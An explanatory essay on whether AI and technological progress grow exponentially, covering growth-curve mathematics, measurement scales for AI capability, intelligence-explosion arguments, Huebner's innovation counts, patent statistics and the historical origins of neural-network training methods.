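# Has AI Progress Been Exponential? Inventions, Computing and the Case for Self-Driven Growth

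## What does it mean to call progress exponential?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Money in a savings account at fixed interest grows this way. The incomes of most countries and the number of transistors on a computer chip have done so over long periods. People also use the word more loosely about technology in general and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular. They often add that intelligent machines help to build their successors and so drive their own growth, or soon will.

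"Exponential" describes the shape of a growth curve, not its speed or cause, though in everyday speech the word is often misleadingly used to mean "fast". *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Computing capacity also grows exponentially, but it doubles every 18 months according to one version of the rule of thumb called Moore's law.

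### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, lies at half the ceiling. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With x₀ for the starting value and t for time, the formulas are:

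- linear: x(t) = x₀ + at, where a is the amount added per period
- exponential: x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt), where g is the growth rate
- logistic: x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−gt)), where K is the ceiling
- hyperbolic: x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T), where T is the date at which the formula breaks down

In the table, every curve starts at 1. The linear one adds 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The logistic one at first grows at about the same rate as the exponential one but levels off towards a ceiling of 100. The hyperbolic one grows without limit as it approaches year 10.

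| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | infinite |

At year 2 the exponential and logistic columns are almost the same, and would be indistinguishable in noisy data. The hyperbolic column has the smallest numbers in the table until year 9. Its first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur before year 10.

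Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date when it predicts infinite growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a well-known model from 1960, when world population was growing hyperbolically, that predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In the comments under Princeton CITP's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population had done so over the long run, as its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano also did not expect the rise to continue forever.

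The doubling time of exponential growth follows from its formula. Call it D. After a time D the quantity has twice its starting value, so x₀ · e^(gD) = 2x₀. Cancel x₀, take the natural logarithm of both sides, and gD = ln 2, or

D = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

The result doesn't depend on the starting value or the date, so an exponential curve has the same doubling time along its whole length. At 3% growth a year, the doubling time is about 23 years. Strictly, g is the continuous rate, and a yearly percentage p corresponds to g = ln(1 + p). The correction hardly matters at 3%, but at 60% a year g is 0.47 and the doubling time is about 18 months, whereas dividing ln 2 by 0.6 would give 14. Work on AI routinely uses the formula. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, models installed computing capacity as K₀ · e^(gt), with time in months, and enters a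 yearly doubling of research capacity as a rate of ln 2 / 12, or about 5.8% a month.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A steeper line means a higher growth rate. On the same chart, linear growth bends downwards, logistic growth starts out straight and then flattens, and hyperbolic growth bends upwards.

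### The problem of scale

All of this assumes that ratios are meaningful. They are for transistors, dollars and hours, where a doubling is a doubling in any unit. Most measures of skill are different. Measurement theory, as *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* sets it out, distinguishes scales by how far they can be relabelled without losing information. An ordinal scale carries only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order will do. An interval scale also has equal steps, so x can be replaced only by a + bx. A ratio scale has a natural zero as well, so its values can only be multiplied by a constant. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Its zero is "a matter of convention or convenience", as the psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote in 1946, quoted in Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)*. Growth by a constant percentage is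 a claim about ratios, so it has no fixed meaning on an interval scale.

Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as chess ratings show. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result, and a player rated 100 points higher should take 64% of the points. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten invents another scale, "ExpElo", by raising a constant to the power of the Elo rating, so that the ratio of two ratings predicts the result. With the constant that the standard Elo formula suggests, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies ExpElo by ten. A program that starts at an Elo rating of 2,000 and gains 50 points a year, roughly the historical pace for chess computers, reaches 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 after 8, 16 and 24 years, which is linear growth. On an ExpElo scale set to start at 1, the same program reaches 10, 100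 and 1,000, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 2.4 years. Yet the two scales make the same predictions for every game. For example, both predict that each version will take 91% of the points against the version from eight years before.

The trick works for any measure that rises steadily. Felten responds by asking which scale is natural. For chess, Felten picks Elo, because chess officials adopted it long before the argument about AI and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly along it. These seem fair reasons to call Elo the customary scale for chess, but it is less clear that they make it a natural scale for intelligence. Sami Liedes, a reader, replied that we really have only a ranking of players, so any growth rate calculated from the ratings is arbitrary. Felten partly conceded the point for chess but argued that other tasks do have a natural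 measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Percentages have their own problems, though. A model that goes from 90% to 99% correct raises its score by only a tenth but cuts its errors tenfold. The score also cannot pass 100%, so even if a model improved at a steady pace, its scores would follow something like an S-curve.

Researchers have tried to get round this by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the index, but its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's later GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-5 15% ahead. Subtracting 100 from every score would put it 67% ahead without changing anything the index measures.

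The best-known measure of AI capability with a natural zero is the time horizon of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes with 50% probability. When the index came out, five points on it matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the twenty points between those two models correspond to about four doublings, or tasks sixteen times as long. Again, the same progress is linear when measured by the index and exponential when measured by the time horizon.

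Hours have meaningful ratios, but equal ratios of hours need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task was for the models. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially, but their result suggests that doublings do not all represent the same gain in ability.

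It is easy to mistake growth in the length of tasks AI can complete for growth in capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a seven-month doubling of AI capabilities and concludes that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 2030. The arithmetic is sound, but seven months is the doubling time METR first reported for task length. The conclusion follows only if capability is proportional to task length, which nobody has shown. The paper does add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

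### Good's explosion and Kurzweil's law

Two texts did much to give the claim its present form. The older is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about machine intelligence, Good had described the process as early as 1959.

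Good also addressed an objection from the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, and the comparison with ordinary brains would no longer apply.

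The argument that each machine could design a better one gives no growth rate, because it doesn't specify how much better or how soon. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten points out that if each generation is harder to improve than the last, and returns diminish steeply enough, a self-improving machine would progress only slightly faster than linearly. Later writers assumed a growth rate. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, machine intelligence grows hyperbolically, doubling in 7.5 months, increasing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18. Exponential growth at 2% a year would need almost 350 years for the same thousandfold gain, and few people would call that an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter asks the more basic question of what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

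The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much broader claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argued that technology, like life, is an evolutionary process in which each stage provides better tools for making the next, so the pace of progress increases exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. Progress with any particular method follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new method then takes over, and in Kurzweil's account the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. The main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It showed computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. On a logarithmic axis the points bend upwards, which Kurzweil called "double" exponential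 growth. Such growth is faster than exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date.

The essay then moves from computing to "all of technology". Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (A steady ten-year doubling gives about 14,800, but Kurzweil also believed that the doubling time was shrinking.) This raises the problem of scale again. Calculations per second per dollar form a ratio scale, as do the counts of internet hosts that Kurzweil also plots, but "progress" has no such unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between paradigm shifts, which depends on which events someone lists.

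### Three claims in one

Kurzweil's essay conflates three claims that can be true or false independently: that the inputs to a technology grow exponentially, that its capabilities grow exponentially, and that the growth is self-driven, meaning the technology is itself a main cause of its further growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish these claims for AI. They estimate that inputs grow about tenfold a year. They say this may produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth "or anything in-between", and they treat self-improvement as a separate factor that could make growth faster than exponential.

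The claim that inputs grow exponentially is the easiest to check, because dollars, chips and arithmetic operations can be counted. Supporting it requires a record long enough to cover many doublings, a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and some reason to prefer that line to the early part of an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues reach their tenfold figure by multiplying annual gains in hardware per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times). Algorithmic efficiency is not purely an input, because researchers measure it by how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed score, which partly reflects capabilities.

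Exponential growth in inputs does not show that capabilities also grow exponentially. According to Felten's post for Princeton CITP, computer chess improved in a nearly straight line on the Elo scale for over thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that if intelligence kept pace with the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Someone defending the exponential claim can always rescale the measure to fit it, as with ExpElo. The claim therefore needs evidence of exponential growth in a unit with a natural zero, preferably one that people had reasons to care about before they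 saw the trend. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet proposed a plausible unit. The obvious candidate is the time horizon, which METR published the following year.

The shape of a growth curve alone cannot show whether the growth is self-driven, because different causes can produce the same curve. Two savings accounts could both grow by 5% a year and have identical balances, even if one grew from interest and the other from an employer's rising yearly payments. AI could likewise grow exponentially because investors put in exponentially more money, in which case its growth would be driven from outside. Better evidence would come from comparing the pace of research with and without AI's help, or from checking whether progress continues at the same pace after spending and the number of human researchers level off.

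A sudden acceleration would also be informative, because smooth rescaling can turn a straight line into a gradual curve but cannot create or remove a sharp kink. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, finds that capabilities on its pooled scale have risen linearly over time, and proposes the method as a way to detect the rapid acceleration that some expect once AI automates AI research. A sudden rise in laboratories' budgets could also produce a kink, so explaining one would require knowing how much the laboratories were spending and what their human researchers were doing at the time.

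## Have patents and inventions grown exponentially?

The obvious way to test the claim that "all of technology" grows exponentially is to count inventions. A count has a natural zero, so it avoids the problem of scale found in measures of skill. Historians keep lists of important inventions, and the United States has kept a register of patents since 1790. Neither record shows steady exponential growth over the long run. The number of inventions has risen slowly and unevenly, and most of the growth in the fastest-growing patent series of recent years comes from one country.

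### Huebner's bell curve

The best-known test is *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California. Huebner started from a list of 8,583 important events in a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bunch and Hellemans, and kept the 7,198 since the Dark Ages. To get a rate of innovation, he divided the number of events in each year by world population. He reasoned that this rate should grow exponentially if technology had no limit, because people with more technology to build on invent more. If technology had a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, peaking about halfway to the limit.

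The data looked more like the bell curve. The rate was highest in the 1840s, and Huebner's fitted curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people. By the time the study came out the rate was about seven, the same as in 1600, according to Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, an article for *New Scientist*. Huebner's formula for the rate r in year t is

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

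where P is world population in billions. The best fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 has k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. With a constant population this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth makes the curve taller and narrower as time passes, and moves the peak to 1873.

Multiplying r by P gives the number of events worldwide each year. Huebner added these up over all past and future years and called the total the economic limit of technology. Beyond it, inventions might be possible but would not be worth their cost, like a canal across the United States. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. But the limit follows from the choice of curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to any set of data would have produced a limit. The 85% also depends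 on the curve's area after 2004, where Huebner had no data.

Huebner fitted an exponential too, to the part of his smooth curve between 1453 and 1873:

L = 1.960 · 1.006963^(T − 1452)

where L is the level of technology in year T, as a percentage of the limit. It grows by 0.7% a year and doubles in about a century, ten times slower than the doubling per decade that Kurzweil claimed for technology as a whole. The good fit is weak evidence of exponential growth, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway. Nor had the two models separated much when Huebner wrote. In 2004 the exponential stood at 90% of the supposed limit and the S-curve at 85%. Only later would they come clearly apart, with 114% against 95% in 2038.

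Huebner's second series, the number of patents granted to US residents each year divided by the US population, did not depend on anyone's choice of events. This rate peaked in 1916. It had fallen by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, according to *Creative Accounting*, a short piece in *Reason* magazine (Bailey, 2005). Huebner noticed the upswing but still thought the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential. He also allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, in which case inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate again.

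### The trouble with dividing by everyone

In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, the Swiss physicist and futurologist Theodore Modis (2005) objected to using world population as the denominator, arguing that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of it. Huebner acknowledged the problem, writing that much of the world's population lives in poor countries whose populations grow fast but which contribute little to new technology. He offered the US patent series as a way around it.

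Dividing by population changes the result a great deal. Huebner himself noted that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. With historical population figures, his formula gives about 22 important events worldwide in 1873 and about 41 a year around 1980, so the number of events peaked about a century later than the number per person.

The reasoning is also flawed, because technology can grow without limit even if the rate of events per head does not rise. If the yearly number of events had kept growing at 0.7%, the rate of Huebner's own exponential, it would have doubled over the twentieth century. World population grew 3.77-fold, so events per head would have fallen by almost half while technology grew exponentially. On Huebner's fitted curve, they fell by about 60%. His data therefore suggest a slowdown, but a much milder one than the bell curve seems to show.

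Huebner pointed out that the decline would be even steeper if he divided by income per head, which grew far faster than population. That seems right, but it is evidence that each invention takes more effort, not that there are fewer inventions.

Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential growth could not last. He told Adler that the world's rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind. That puts technology at half its ceiling, compared with Huebner's estimate of 85%.

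### The trouble with one book

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and so could not measure innovation. The complaint is fair, because the count depends heavily on the editors' taste. Bunch and Hellemans include 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner thought that such entries made the decline look smaller than it was, since the later missions added little that was new. Kurzweil's own list of paradigm shifts is open to the same complaint.

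One book might still be representative. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 the researcher Woodley compared Huebner's numbers with three other indices and found that they agreed well. The correlation with the figures in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* was 0.865. This is reassuring about the earlier centuries, but Murray's inventory stops at 1950, so it cannot confirm the later decline. Two lists can also agree because their compilers relied on similar reference works and left out similar things.

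John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed innovation that was moving "under the hood", as he told Adler, into computing processes that people no longer notice. A modern car does the same job as an old one, but a great deal of computation goes into its design and supply chain. Huebner replied that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology fail to notice it. That seems hasty, since a better process can matter a lot without being visible. But Smart's argument doesn't add much support to the exponential claim either, because these less visible innovations haven't been counted and so their growth can't be plotted.

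### What became of the forecasts

Huebner's curve falls below three important events a year per billion people in 2024. That was the highest rate of the Dark Ages, and it led to headlines about a new Dark Age, although Huebner said he was not predicting one. With about eight billion people alive, three per billion is about 24 events worldwide a year. An exact test would require the same editors to extend their list by the same standards. But if a routine shuttle mission is important enough to count, an editor could probably find 24 events in any recent year.

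Patents allow a firmer test. Smart had already objected, as Bailey reports, that newer data put US patents per head at 95% of their peak. Every point on Huebner's chart of ten-year averages is below 400 patents a year per million people. FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that US residents received 167,115 utility patents (the American term for ordinary patents on inventions) in 2019, or about 509 per million people. The average for 2016 to 2020 was about 470 a year. The rate was well above its old peak when, according to the bell curve, it should have been falling towards zero.

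That series ends in 2020. *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, from NCSES, the statistical agency of the US National Science Foundation, covers later years but counts patents by owner rather than by first-named inventor. US owners received 179,000 patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, a fall from about 545 per million people to 447. If the ratio between the two counts stayed the same, the 2024 figure by inventor would be about 417 per million, still slightly above Huebner's chart.

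The number of US utility patents issued each year to owners of all nationalities has stopped growing. The US patent office issued about 325,800 in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024, and *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) describes a plateau that began in 2021. Applications may be declining. They fell by 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019, according to *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), a release from IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data.

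Huebner's forecast of decline failed, but the series doesn't look exponential either. The rate halved over about seventy years, more than doubled over the next thirty-four, and then slipped back. Growth of even 1% a year would have multiplied it by 2.7 in a century, and the gain since 1916 is far smaller.

### What a patent count measures

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Examiners should grant one only if the invention is new, not obvious and of practical use. Patent counts therefore cover inventions that somebody thought worth paying to protect and that an examiner approved. A patent on an engine counts the same as a patent on a hinge. Most patents prove to be worth little even to their owners, who must pay renewal fees to keep them. According to *Patents highlights*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization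 (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, only about 35% of patents stayed in force for ten years after filing, and 17% for the full 20.

Changes in the law can raise or lower the number of patents without any change in inventiveness. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, and in 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that proved more favourable to patent owners. Patents per person began a long recovery soon afterwards. Researchers may have become more inventive, but the courts may also explain part of the recovery.

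WIPO warns that the number of grants also depends on how many applications patent examiners can handle and how long they take. About 4.7 million applications were waiting worldwide in 2024, excluding China, whose figures were incomplete. US grants may have stayed at 325,000 a year partly because the number of examiners was also stable.

Business strategy also affects patent counts. Some firms file in bulk to block rivals or to have something to trade in a dispute, while others prefer secrecy. When US applications fell in 2025, Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS wondered whether research departments were relying more on trade secrets. If so, the count would fall even though invention continued at the same rate.

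### Two world series that disagree

Worldwide patent applications come closer to exponential growth than any other broad patent series. They rose 1.9-fold between 2010 and 2024, from just under 2 million to 3.7 million, a rate of 4.7% a year and a doubling time of about 15 years. In November 2026 WIPO (2026) reported a record 3.9 million for 2025, up 6%, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. When reporting the 2024 figures, WIPO described the long-term trend as "reflecting the accelerating pace of innovation worldwide".

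The number of international patent applications has barely grown in recent years. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), an inventor can file one application that keeps open the option of seeking patents in many countries. It costs more than filing at home, so applicants tend to use it for inventions they expect to be valuable abroad. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) counts about 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, up 0.7% from 2024. Applications grew by an average of 0.1% a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, they would take about 700 years to double.

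China accounts for most of the difference. Applicants in China filed 1.9 million of the 3.9 million applications of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). The United States came second with 489,766. The worldwide total counts some inventions several times because their owners apply in several countries, so statisticians group all the applications for one invention into a patent family. The number of new families rose from 0.95 million in 2008 to 2.17 million in 2022, WIPO reports, and those from China rose from about 165,800 to about 1.5 million. The number from the rest of the world therefore fell from about 780,000 to about 670,000.

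Few Chinese patent families reach other countries, and 96.7% of Chinese families were filed at a single office. China produced nearly 70% of all families in 2022, but only 12.4% of the 2020 and 2021 families that included a filing outside the applicant's home country. The United States produced 20.6% of those internationally filed families and Japan 18%.

Subsidies are part of the explanation. For years Chinese local governments paid people and firms to file patents, often enough to cover the fees. In 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to these payments by 2025. Yet applications at the Chinese office grew by 9% in 2024, so subsidies cannot explain all of the growth. China has also greatly increased its spending on research. Chinese applicants' filings abroad, which few would make just to collect a subsidy, grew 3.6-fold between 2014 and 2024.

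Patents on AI have grown faster than any of these totals. NCSES counts 7,026 patent families granted worldwide in 2010 and 109,682 in 2024, an average growth of 22% a year. The rate rose from 12% a year before 2018 to 43% a year between 2018 and 2022, then fell to 22%. Inventors in China received three-quarters of the 2024 total. In the rest of the world, the number quadrupled between 2010 and 2022 and then stayed level at around 27,000 or 28,000 a year. Offices usually take several years to grant a patent, so these grants mostly reflect research from around 2020, but few people would conclude from the plateau that AI research outside China stopped growing then.

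| Series | Period | Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications worldwide | 2010–2024 | 1.9-fold | 4.7% | 15 years |
| International (PCT) applications | 2020–2025 | about +0.5% | 0.1% | about 700 years |
| Patent families, world | 2008–2022 | 2.3-fold | 6% | 12 years |
| Patent families, China | 2008–2022 | 9-fold | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Patent families, rest of the world | 2008–2022 | about −15% | −1% | none |
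| AI patent families, world | 2010–2024 | 16-fold | 22% | 3.5 years |
| AI patent families, rest of the world | 2010–2024 | 4.3-fold | 11% | 7 years |

The growth rates in the table are averages between two dates, so they would be the same for an exponential, a straight line or a series of jumps with the same endpoints.

### Weighing patents by quality

One way researchers have tried to separate important patents from trivial ones is to look for new combinations of technologies. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues traced these codes through patents from 1790 to 2010. They counted a patent as a new combination if its codes had never been joined before, and as a refinement if it reused an existing set. Both kinds kept roughly constant shares of all patents, so new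 combinations grew about as fast as patents did. New codes, however, appeared much more slowly as time went on.

In theory, combining ideas could produce explosive growth. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled research as the pairing of existing ideas, some of which yield good new ones. The number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so 210 ideas make 21,945 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which growth looks roughly exponential for five periods, but from the sixth, each new batch of ideas is far larger than all the previous ones combined. The patent record contains no such explosion. The number of possible combinations became practically infinite, but the number that people patented only kept pace with patenting in general. Weitzman's explanation was that people's capacity to work through ideas, rather than the supply of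 ideas, eventually limits growth.

Another method, used in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compares the text of US patents since 1840 with that of earlier and later patents. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The investment firm Pictet, which built a model on the same idea, treats the difference as a sign of novelty and the resemblance as a sign of influence. Kelly and colleagues called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs and found that they came in waves. Electricity and transport drove the wave of the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove that of the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications have driven the one since the 1980s. These repeated peaks fit neither Huebner's single bell curve nor a steady exponential.

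The most disputed method uses citations. Park, Leahey and Funk applied it to 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (*Nature*, 2023). They reasoned that a disruptive invention makes its predecessors obsolete, so later patents cite it without citing what it built on. Their measure, the CD index, is the average score of all later patents that cite the invention, its predecessors or both. A patent scores +1 if it cites only the invention, −1 if it cites both and 0 if it cites only the predecessors. If six later patents cite only the invention, two cite both and two cite only the predecessors, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

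Between 1980 and 2010, the average disruption index for patents fell by between 79% and 92%, depending on the field. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) quotes Park and colleagues, who attributed this partly to inventors' "reliance on a narrower set of existing knowledge". Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive patents per year had stayed about the same. The average fell because the number of less disruptive patents grew.

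Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline was an artefact of the data. If a patent has no recorded references, later patents cannot cite it together with its predecessors, so a single citation automatically gives it an index of +1, the maximum. The databases contained many such entries, especially for earlier years, although most of the original documents did have references. As the records became more complete, the share of false maximum scores fell, which lowered the average. Holst and colleagues showed that even random citations would have produced a similar decline. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* had already raised a related objection, that the patent data left out citations to anything before 1976, which made the patents of the early 1980s look more disruptive than they were.

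Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when the entries without references are left out. They may well be right, but the decline could still be smaller than the original figures of 80% or 90%, which now look doubtful.

### Do inventions add or multiply?

Even a perfect count of important inventions would not be enough to tell whether technology grows exponentially. In Huebner's total, every event adds the same amount. If inventions worked that way, technology could grow exponentially only if the number of inventions per year did too, and outside China that number has clearly not grown exponentially in recent years. But many inventions improve something by a percentage. If engineers made 100 small inventions a year and each raised the efficiency of a process by 0.1%, efficiency would grow by about 10.5% a year and double about every seven years,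 even if the number of patents per year stayed constant. The number of patents could also grow exponentially while technology improved linearly, if the average patent became less and less valuable.

Patent counts are even weaker evidence on whether technology drives its own growth. In the broad series, the rise in Chinese patent families comes closest to an exponential, and its known causes include government policy and research spending, which come from outside the technology.

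Measuring what a technology can do is a better way to test claims about it. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested this to Adler in 2005 as an alternative to Huebner's list. He proposed tracking the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. "Some have followed exponential trends, some have not," he said.

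## What does the age of the underlying mathematics show?

One way to find out whether new ideas are arriving faster is to count inventions, and another is to look at the age of the ideas in use. Science and AI rely on mathematics that people worked out generations or centuries ago. Some people infer from this that recent progress consists of using old ideas, and that new ones are not arriving any faster.

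The premise is largely true. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that virtually all the fundamental concepts of modern AI predate 2000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the core ideas behind learning from data back several centuries, though it describes many of the methods as recent. It is less clear whether the conclusion follows.

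### One training step, dated

A single training step of a neural network shows how old the parts are. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to the right answer. Here is a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output ŷ:

- h = max(0, w₁x)
- ŷ = w₂h

Suppose the input is 2, the right answer y is 10, and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. Then h = 2 and ŷ = 6, which is 4 too low. The squared error, L = (ŷ − y)², is 16.

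The chain rule shows how much L would change if each weight changed slightly, by multiplying the slopes of the calculations between that weight and L. L changes with the output at a rate of 2(ŷ − y) = −8, and the output changes with w₂ at a rate of h = 2, so L changes with w₂ at a rate of −8 × 2 = −16. For w₁, the slopes after −8 are w₂, which is 3, and the input, which is 2, so the rate is −8 × 3 × 2 = −48. Both rates are negative, so a small increase in either weight reduces the error.

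Gradient descent then moves each weight by a small multiple of its rate, in the direction that lowers the error. With a multiple of 0.01, w₂ rises to 3.16 and w₁ to 1.48. The output is now 9.35, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 0.42.

Large language models repeat this step with billions of weights. Unlike the toy network, they give a probability for each possible next word, and their measure of error comes from information theory. If a model gave the actual next word a probability p, the error is −log₂ p bits, which is two bits for a probability of 1/4 and one bit for a probability of 1/2. The models' calculations also follow a design called the transformer.

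| Part | Role in the step | Usual attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | Traces the error back to each weight | Leibniz, 1676 |
| Conditional probability | Describes how likely each next word is, given the earlier ones | Bayes, 1763; Markov, 1906 |
| Least squares | Turns the errors into one number to reduce | Legendre, 1805 |
| Gradient descent | Moves the weights so that the error falls | Cauchy, 1847 |
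| Information theory | Replaces squared error in language models | Shannon, 1948 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Uses a random sample of the data at each step | Robbins and Monro, 1951 |
| Rectified linear unit | The max(0, ·) in the hidden unit | Fukushima, 1969 |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | Finds the rates for all weights in one backward pass | Linnainmaa, 1970 |
| Transformer | Arranges the calculations in language models | Google researchers, 2017 |

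Schmidhuber writes that Leibniz published the chain rule in 1676, in a memoir with a sign error, but this memoir was probably a private manuscript. Leibniz's first publication on calculus came in 1684, and Schmidhuber's earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), lists the 1676 text only as a memoir that used the rule. The French mathematician Guillaume de l'Hôpital described the rule in a textbook of 1696.

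Legendre was the first to publish the method of least squares, but historians also credit Gauss with unpublished work from about 1795, and *Dive into Deep Learning* names only Gauss. Bayes often appears in lists like this one, although an ordinary training step never applies Bayes's rule. Schmidhuber credits Laplace, or possibly Nicholas Saunderson, with Bayesian reasoning.

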